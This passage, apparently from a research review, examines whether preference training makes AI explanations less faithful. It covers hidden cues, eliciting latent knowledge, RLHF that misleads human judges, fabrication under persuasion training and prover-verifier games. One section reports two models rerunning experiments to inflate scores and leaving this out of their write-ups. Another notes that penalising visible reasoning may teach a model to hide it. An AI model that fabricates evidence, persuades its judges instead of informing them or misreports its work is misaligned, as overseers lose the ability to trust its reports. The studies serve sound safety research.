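| Gap | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Acknowledgment with the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **BiasQA** | | |
| Stereotyped answers with the occupation | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotyped answers without the occupation | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Gap | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Acknowledgment with the occupation | 23.3% | 30.3% |

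Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the reward model promotes deceptive explanations in both tasks. The evidence from maths is weaker than the rise to 93.6% suggests. Accuracy rose even more without the solution, so the reward model was also good at picking correct answers that didn't depend on the cue. The gap between the two conditions narrowed, but it couldn't have grown much, because the control's 78.6% accuracy limited it to 21.4 points. The fall in acknowledgment is only two or three of the 254 test problems and could easily be chance. Selection clearly failed to make the model admit to using the solutions, but these averages don't show that it made the explanations less faithful.

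In BiasQA, choosing the highest-scoring response almost tripled the effect of the occupation on the answer. The difference in stereotyped answers between prompts with and without the occupation grew by 13.3 points, while the difference in acknowledgment grew by only 8.7. This is better evidence of a loss of faithfulness, though the acknowledgment figures are rough. The language model that detected acknowledgments agreed with the researchers' labels on only 79% of a sample of BiasQA responses, compared with 95% in maths.

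The researchers also counted individual unfaithful responses. They classed a response as unfaithful if it gave the correct or stereotyped answer without acknowledging the cue, and if a response to the prompt without the cue didn't give that answer. In both tasks, this count rose steadily as the reward model chose from more responses.

In maths, however, much of this rise would come from comparing the best of 16 responses with the cue to one random response without it. The best responses were right 93.6% of the time and the random ones 56.4%, so at least 37% of the pairs must have contained one correct answer and one wrong one. When the reward model chose the best response in both conditions, the gap in accuracy was only 15 points.

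### Training on the reward model's choices

**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, changes the language model itself. For each prompt $x$, Ferreira and colleagues generated ten responses and took the ones with the highest and lowest reward scores, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original model, the loss is:

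$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The researchers tried two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. They tested each trained model both by having it choose the most likely word at every step and by taking the majority result from 16 random responses. The table shows each figure before and after training. The gap is again the difference made by the cue, in percentage points.

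| Task | Responses | Reward model | Gap | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | Most likely | 8B | 18.1 → 22.8 | 24.8% → 25.7% |
| Math Book | Most likely | 27B | 18.1 → 23.9 | 24.8% → 27.2% |
| Math Book | Majority | 8B | 26.4 → 33.6 | 27.2% → 34.0% |
| Math Book | Majority | 27B | 26.4 → 33.3 | 27.2% → 33.9% |
| BiasQA | Most likely | 8B | 4.8 → 7.9 | 13.7% → 13.2% |
| BiasQA | Most likely | 27B | 4.8 → 17.6 | 13.7% → 20.8% |
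| BiasQA | Majority | 8B | 10.5 → 8.0 | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| BiasQA | Majority | 27B | 10.5 → 20.9 | 14.1% → 25.0% |

The gap grew in seven of the eight comparisons, while the matching gap in acknowledgment grew less or shrank. The share of unfaithful explanations rose in six and fell in two. This evidence is stronger than the count from choosing the best of 16, because each comparison uses the same trained model and produces responses the same way with and without the cue.

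A smaller language model with 3 billion parameters also showed a wider gap in seven of eight comparisons. In maths, the share of unfaithful explanations in its majority results rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with both reward models.

The effect of preference training on faithfulness depended heavily on the reward model, even within a single task. In BiasQA, training the larger language model with the 27B reward model increased the share of unfaithful explanations, while training it with the 8B reward model reduced that share slightly.

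The majority figures probably overstate concealment, because an acknowledgment counts only if most of the 16 responses contain one. Before training, the larger language model acknowledged stereotypes in 26.3% of its most likely responses but in only 2.6% of its majority results.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues proposed giving the reward model some of the missing information. For each response, they get a second response to the same prompt without the cue. If the answers differ, they add a disclaimer to the original response before the reward model scores it. In maths the disclaimer reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model can then penalise a hidden violation as it would an admitted one, without retraining.

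The basic version adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. A targeted version adds it only if the answer is correct with the cue but not without it or, in BiasQA, stereotyped with the cue but not without it. The table shows the results of choosing the best of 16 responses with the 27B reward model.

| | No disclaimer | Basic version | Targeted version | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
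| Math Book accuracy | 93.6% | 92.3% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| Math Book acknowledgment | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| BiasQA stereotyped answers | 72.4% | 65.7% | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA acknowledgment | 30.3% | 30.3% | 29.0% | 8.1% |

The targeted version closed 41% of the gap in maths and 71% in BiasQA, while the basic version closed 9% and 32%. Acknowledgment hardly changed in either task, so the repair didn't make the model more candid. If it made the chosen responses more faithful, it did so by favouring answers that didn't depend on the cue, which left less to conceal.

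The maths result may also overstate the benefit. The targeted version adds the disclaimer only to correct answers, so it can lower accuracy by penalising correct answers that didn't rely on the solutions. Such an answer still gets the disclaimer whenever the single comparison response is wrong, and responses produced without the solution are wrong about 44% of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues found that adding the disclaimer to every response did little to close the gap. To close it, the disclaimer therefore has to appear on only some responses, but this control doesn't show that they have to be the ones that used the cue. Adding the disclaimer to randomly chosen correct answers would test that.

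The repair also helped when the researchers used it to prepare the DPO data. Across the two reward models and two ways of responding, the basic version reduced the BiasQA gap by an average of 7.8 points and the targeted version by 6.9. Unfaithful explanations were less common than with ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest improvement was in BiasQA, where their share fell from 25.0% to 7.5% in one comparison.

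In maths, the targeted version reduced the gap by an average of only 2.4 points, and the basic version mostly failed. In the majority results, every repaired model still gave unfaithful explanations more often than the model did before DPO (31.6% to 35.2%, compared with 27.2%).

Modest evidence suggests that the benefit carries over to other material. When models trained on Math Book were tested on 300 programming questions, the targeted version reduced the gap in three of four comparisons and the basic version in two.

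The main practical limitation is that a developer has to know which cue to remove. Swapping postcodes in the reoffending case, for example, helps only a developer who already suspects the postcode. For the targeted version, the developer also has to know which answer the cue favours. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model check the prompt for sensitive information on a prepared list and rewrite it without that information, but they haven't tested this. Other researchers reward faithful explanations directly.

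### Is the effect general?

Ferreira and colleagues designed their tasks so that a model explaining its answer honestly would have to admit to breaking an instruction. Many questions involve no such conflict, and the evidence on those is mixed.

Bao and colleagues compared the original Mistral-7B with a version trained on example responses and a third version also trained with DPO. The average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell at each stage, from 0.204 to 0.179 and then to 0.138. The direct effect of the instruction on the answer rose from 0.111 to 0.156 after training on examples, then fell to 0.066 after DPO. The drop after DPO is an improvement because irrelevant changes to the instruction had less influence on the answer when the reasoning stayed the same.

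The fall in the effect of reasoning from 0.179 to 0.138 suggests that preference training weakened the connection between reasoning and answer, but lower accuracy could also explain it. Bao and colleagues measure the effect through accuracy, and average accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.5%. A model with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose when researchers corrupt its reasoning. The effect grew, however, on one set of logic questions. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports the same 0.138 for a DPO version of Mistral-7B, so its result is probably not independent confirmation.

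Mayne and colleagues found the opposite trend when they ran their prediction test on Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. At both model sizes they tested, the explanations became more useful during later training, which included example responses, DPO and rewards for correct answers. By the end, the larger model's explanations produced 34.3% of the possible improvement in predictions. The results don't isolate the effect of DPO and cover only one family of models, but they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that preference training makes explanations less faithful.

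Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness came from models' difficulty explaining the factors most relevant to the task, with little sign of hidden bias. If models had learned to conceal embarrassing reasons, their explanations should be most misleading when researchers change a sensitive detail. In predictions of people's income, however, changing sex, race or age made almost no difference to the likelihood of a highly misleading explanation. Changing education made one about 1.4 times as likely, and changing occupation about 1.25 times.

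The researchers did find individual exceptions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

These studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. An explanation can help an observer predict most answers and still leave out a forbidden cue. The results also fit the idea that training for approval reduces faithfulness mainly when an honest explanation would get less approval than a dishonest one, though no experiment has tested this by varying only the size of that difference.

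### Other possible causes

Other stages of training can also affect a model's explanations. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, training on example responses had already weakened the effect of reasoning before DPO began. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, training Olmo 3 on example responses without extended reasoning made its explanations less useful for prediction.

Many developers also reward a model simply for reaching the correct answer. This encourages accurate reasoning only when it helps the model find the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that such training generally reduced the faithfulness of reasoning in models that take images as input. The paper used a language model to judge faithfulness from the responses, so the finding mainly concerns whether the reasoning fits the answer.

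Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. But Anthropic also found that rewarding correct answers made explanations modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. Training on answers alone can apparently improve or worsen explanations, depending on what the model learns to do.

A preference for short responses could also affect faithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* compared responses that mentioned a cue with responses that didn't. Choosing the shorter response would have favoured the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. But in Anthropic's tests, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so the effect of rewarding brevity may depend on the model and the task.

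A less obvious cause is the penalty for departing from the original model. Developers often include one to keep the text readable and stop the model from drifting too far. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, training maximises the average value of:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty for diverging from the original model usually covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose the original model would write "I'll copy the answer from the solutions" with a probability of 0.001, because the prompt forbids copying. If the trained model writes that sentence with a probability of 0.5, the penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times \log 500$, or about 0.62. If both models write a conventional sentence about solving the problem with a probability of 0.5, there is no penalty for that sentence. If the model can copy the answer after writing either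 sentence, training favours the conventional one, even if the reward depends only on the answer.

This makes it harder to interpret the DPO results, because DPO includes such a penalty and Ferreira and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.1. Some of the concealment they found after DPO could come from keeping the model close to its original way of writing rather than from the reward model's preferences. The penalty can't explain the rise in stereotyped answers when they chose the best of 16 responses, because that method involves no training.

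## Could stronger systems learn to persuade their judges instead of informing them?

Reward models miss unacknowledged cues because they receive only the prompt and the response. The researchers who planted those cues could still catch the omission. Some AI safety researchers worry that nobody could catch such an omission when a system answers questions too hard for any available judge.

Some argue that if training rewards a system for convincing a judge, it favours whatever the judge finds convincing, true or false. A capable system can also predict how the judge will react, since it has learned about people from their writing and receives the judge's verdicts throughout training. On hard questions, a convincing falsehood may be easier to produce than a truth the judge can check, so training would favour the falsehood. This could happen even if the system doesn't want to deceive.

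Some invented numbers show when the argument applies. Suppose a system that tries to answer honestly finds the right answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a right answer with probability $a$. When it finds no answer, it admits this and earns nothing. If it instead writes a polished defence of a false answer, the judge accepts that with probability $b$. Training favours the false answer when:

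$$b > p\,a$$

On an easy question, $p$ and $a$ might both be 0.95 and $b$ only 0.10, so honesty scores about 0.90 and the false answer 0.10. On a hard question, $p$ might be 0.40, $a$ 0.70 and $b$ 0.50, so honesty scores 0.28 and the false answer 0.50. The argument therefore depends on judges being poor at spotting false answers to the questions that matter.

### Two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the problem by imagining a building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates the equipment that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. The AI then carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that loses the diamond but feeds the camera a false picture would look good too.

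The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the false picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay honest on the rest.

They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and outputs that conclusion.

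| Camera picture | What happened | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal | Thief took the diamond | No | No |
| Diamond in place | Thief took it and faked the picture | No | Yes |

If people can label only scenes like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training loss, so nothing in the data favours the translator. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 scenes, a perfect translator's answers differ from 100 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's answers match them all.

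Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone doesn't guarantee a translator, and that training also needs some other pressure towards one. A person could stage tampering that an observer would miss, then label the scene truthfully. That would penalise a reporter that simulates the observer, but one that simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of would still answer correctly. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the predictor might still use facts about the equipment that neither the labellers nor their assistants ever discover.

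They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely that failure is. They don't claim that training will produce the simulator, and they even find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already understands the scene. The argument shows that good performance on easy questions can't distinguish the two reporters, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce the wrong one.

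The SmartVault questions are about the outside world, whereas an explanation is about the model itself. Suppose a model used a defendant's postcode to predict that the defendant would reoffend. Asked why, a direct translator would cite the postcode, while a human simulator would cite the defendant's earlier convictions. Explanations are harder in one respect, because people can label simple pictures of a diamond correctly but can't see what produced even a simple prediction.

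### Do models report less than they have worked out?

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) states that recent evidence makes the gap between the two reporters "empirical rather than purely theoretical". It cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a network's internal activity. These findings suggest that a model can have useful knowledge before it reliably expresses it, but they don't show that training for approval widens the gap.

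*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the products' prices. The assistant had a table of product details, which listed the feature as present or absent in the cheapest product, or left the entry blank.

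Before training, the assistant said the feature was present in 11.8% of cases where the table showed it was absent, and in 20.9% of cases where the entry was blank. After training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The association between the table and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probability it gave each option as its internal belief. The training changed these beliefs much less than it changed the sales talk. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

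The multiple-choice answer is also an output, so it offers only indirect evidence of what the network represents. The trained assistant isn't quite a human simulator, because it claimed whatever would please customers, not what they would believe based on what they could see. A customer who can see only the price has no grounds to conclude that a phone supports 5G. But the experiment shows that a small model gave less accurate reports after approval training, even though more accurate information was still available from it.

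### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, makes people worse at judging its work. The study used two language models with 7 billion parameters each.

One model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences.

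The other model wrote Python programs. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, although problems had 34 tests on average.

People then judged the results. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives approval in percentage points. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

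| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

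After training, the arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

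As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of approval. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after approval training. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the experiment

Other researchers later inspected the code and found conditions that the paper hadn't described. During training, the question-answering model received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each passage. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

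The critics thought this left the model little to learn except persuasion. The programming task had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics doubted that these limits explained most of the programming result.

They then reran the passage experiment with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next they gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%.

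To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics shortened the passages again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or the original prompts. They concluded that faults in the set-up had probably inflated the reported effects considerably, although they still considered the underlying risk plausible.

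Their replication covered only one of the three set-ups and included no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives many wrong answers, and nobody measured how convincing those were. The replication is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary preference training leaves accuracy unchanged on this task, but weaker evidence about whether people would accept the remaining errors.

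The original authors defended the limited reward model as part of the design in a reply that the critics published with their findings. They argued that real judges often can't read a long source in the time they have, and that earlier studies of weak judges had also withheld the text. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had not instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

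The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the model. The safety argument does assume a judge who can't check the source, but it also assumes a system that has worked out more than the judge has. A model given a tenth of the passage usually hasn't worked out the answer. The passage experiment therefore shows that approval can select for persuasive guesses when neither the model nor the judge can determine the truth. The programming experiment is closer to the safety argument because most of its problems were complete.

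When the critics reproduced the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers, while still writing arguments that appealed to the passage. Such an argument can't be a faithful account of the choice if the model would have picked the same letter for almost any question. But the model Wen and colleagues released from before the approval training already answered B 88.5% of the time, so most of this unfaithfulness was present at the start, and approval training failed to remove it.

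### Rewarding persuasion itself

Ordinary preference training mixes persuasion with helpfulness, style and much else. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion almost alone. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. If $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and $\mu_3$ the final one, the reward was:

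$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

The last term rewarded the correct format. If the juror's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the prosecutor earned 0.8, whether or not its claims were true. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so a second model could check for claims that the list didn't support.

Training a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters on a stubborn juror, whose belief started at 0.1, increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training on a neutral juror, whose belief started at 0.5, led to less fabrication. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had never trained on.

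Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. They earned the same reward as fabrications with equal effect, so training could lead to whichever was easier to find.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutor could recognise its own fabrications. In the case of Thomas Millwood, who was killed in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, they showed the model the evidence and asked whether it was true that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. In other versions of the test, they asked the same kind of question during the trial, just before the point where the model had made the claim.

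The model could identify some fabrications as false, which the researchers class as deception, and accepted others as true, which they class as hallucination. Given the same set of fabricated claims, models from later in training accepted more of them. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it.

Training to persuade also weakened the model's ability to tell what the record supported. This complicates the safety argument, in which a system works out the truth and reports something else. Liang and colleagues found instead that their assistant's beliefs changed less than its claims, but it only had to read one entry in a table. Neither study shows which pattern would hold in a much more capable system. The juror in these trials was a language model, and people might be harder or easier to fool.

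Wei and colleagues' best remedy combined guidance on acceptable arguments, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. Training the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. A general weakness of penalties is that penalising bad reasoning a monitor can see may teach a model to hide it.

### Training for text that people can check

If the danger comes from judges who can't spot false answers, developers could try to make them easier to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. They wanted *legible* solutions, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are correct.

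Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these later solutions more slowly and less accurately than the model's earlier ones. This is one argument for rewarding human approval, because a reward that ignores readers can produce reasoning that people can barely follow.

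Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between two models. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger *prover* wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it had to be correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role it had to be wrong and convincing. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, compared with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward was:

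$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. If the verifier gave a helpful prover's solution a score of 1.2, the prover's reward was 1.2 when the solution was correct and −1.2 when it was wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest tricks.

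By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had at the start, and the prover solved many more problems. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the "legibility tax". The verifiers also became harder to fool. In a separate attack, the researchers rewarded a prover only for being convincing, and counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Such attacks could still succeed until the fourth round against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, but they failed from the first round of retraining onwards against a verifier ten times that size.

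The game also made the sneaky prover better at deception. Its errors grew subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs a suitable gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It failed when the two were the same size and when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller.

The game's main limit is that it relies on problems with known answers. The prover's reward depends on whether the solution is correct, so it isn't trained on approval alone. Kirchner and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which debates between models trained only to persuade helped non-expert judges reach the truth. A judge may do better when a second persuader has a reason to expose the first one's falsehoods.

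Legibility also differs from faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues point out that legibility concerns whether a reader can verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". They suggest a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its own reasoning separate from the proof it shows people. Readers of the proof would then learn nothing about how the model found the answer.

### Do larger models explain themselves less faithfully?

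Larger models generally didn't do worse than smaller ones in the prediction tests of faithfulness by Mayne and colleagues, which suggests that greater capability doesn't by itself make explanations less faithful. Among six Qwen 3 models, the larger the model, the more its explanations helped others predict its answers. Gemma 3 models also tended to improve with size, while models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family showed no clear trend.

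The share of highly misleading explanations, which led every predictor to the wrong answer, was usually lower for the larger model in a family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

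Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. One earlier study found that faithfulness improves with size, but others reported mixed or negative results.

These results count against a steady decline, but they test the safety argument only indirectly. The questions covered topics like heart disease, income and bank marketing, where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how such benign cases relate to ones where a model might try to hide its reasoning. Their score is also an average, so a system could score well overall and still fail on the few questions where honesty would lose it approval.

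The explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, where they achieved 6.0% of the possible improvement in prediction, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. This might be because approval matters more in moral questions, or because the models' choices there are harder to put into words.

### Overstated research reports

Current systems sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a method of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method devised by people, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

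Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless technique look effective. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

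These reports were unfaithful by the standard used for other explanations, because they omitted something that had produced the reported result. They contained few direct falsehoods, so a reader who checked each statement could still have been misled. The evidence is unusually clear because Epoch AI could compare the reports with the transcripts. Someone with only the report would have had to repeat the experiments to find what was omitted.

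The test doesn't show that approval training caused any of this. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, meaning the models pursued a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But they say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The task itself asked for a better score, which alone could explain the reruns. The models may also have learned from the research papers in their training data to oversell novelty. Finding the cause would require giving the same task to versions of one model that differ only in their preference training, then comparing each write-up with its transcript.

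## Can an explainer for a classifier be trained on causes instead of approval?

Developers can use deletion tests to train an explainer as well as to check its explanations, either alongside human reasons or in place of them. They can also build the classifier so that it can use only what the explanation shows.

### Predicting from the highlight alone

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) describe FRESH, a method with three components. A support model learns to classify whole texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a set length. A predictor then learns the task from these extracts and never receives the rest of the text. The scores don't have to explain the support model well, because the extract only has to explain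 the predictor.

Like Lei and colleagues' design, this method guarantees only that no word outside the extract influenced the predictor. Some words inside the extract may also have had no influence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't show how the predictor uses the extract or why the extractor chose it. The support model reads the whole text, so a word like "Iran" could still determine which words reach the predictor.

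The table compares the best version of FRESH on each dataset with a model given the whole input. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Share of text kept | Whole text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of short film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Tone of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
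| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label texts from the extracts alone, as the predictor does. They labelled 92% of film reviews correctly from FRESH's unbroken passages, compared with 99% from human rationales and 84% from random passages. On reading comprehension they got 69% right, barely better than the 65% from random passages. They found unbroken passages much easier to read than scattered words on that task (3.68 against 2.50 out of 5), and the predictor performed about equally well with either. A developer could therefore choose the format that readers prefer and keep the faithfulness guarantee.

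Human approval is riskier as a guide to which words the extractor should pick. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, tested FRESH and a version of it trained to match human rationales. With that training, the predictor's F1 score fell from 94.0 to 74.8 on film reviews and from 64.5 to 38.4 on reading comprehension, though it hardly changed on two other datasets. On commonsense questions with five possible answers, accuracy was 20.4%, no better than guessing, but plain FRESH reached only 24.8%, compared with 63.6% for a model that read the whole question. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* likewise found that a good sufficiency score for human rationales doesn't predict that they will improve classification.

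A2R+P, another select-then-predict system trained on human rationales, highlighted much the same words as people did in the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", but then predicted "positive". When five annotators used its highlights to guess its predictions on 50 sentences, they were right 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were still slightly more confident than with the highlights of any other trained system in the study.

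### Adding faithfulness to the loss

The method that Chan and colleagues propose, UNIREX, lets the classifier read the whole text. A learned extractor scores the words, and the two train together on four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The weights $\alpha$ set how much each term counts. The plausibility loss $L_{\text{plaus}}$ penalises the extractor for giving low scores to words that people marked. For the other two terms, let $\ell(z)$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label when it reads $z$, and let $\hat{R}$ be the highlighted words:

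$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\ \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus \hat{R})\big) + m$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m,\ \ell(\hat{R}) - \ell(x)\big) + m$$

The margin $m$, which can differ between the two terms, limits the reward for a very large gap. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.19 if removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and 0.94 if the probability falls only to 0.85.

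Picking the top-scoring words is a discrete step that gives no usable gradient, so when the classifier and extractor are separate networks, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses train only the classifier. The extractor learns only from human rationales. The highlights become more faithful because the classifier comes to depend on them. In a second design, the two networks share a text encoder, which learns from every loss.

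Removing one faithfulness loss at a time from the shared design mainly hurt the matching score. These results are for the short film-review sentences.

| Losses | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.826 | 93.7% |
| Without sufficiency | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.828 | 93.6% |
| Without comprehensiveness | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.837 | 94.2% |

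Chan and colleagues used integrated gradients as the explainer when they tested training without the plausibility loss, so that comparison is less exact. Comprehensiveness was 0.292 and sufficiency was 0.171, but AUPRC was only 0.481.

They removed both faithfulness losses from the design with separate networks. The table shows how the scores changed when they trained the extractor with all four losses instead of on human rationales alone. The last column is accuracy or F1, depending on the dataset.

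| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
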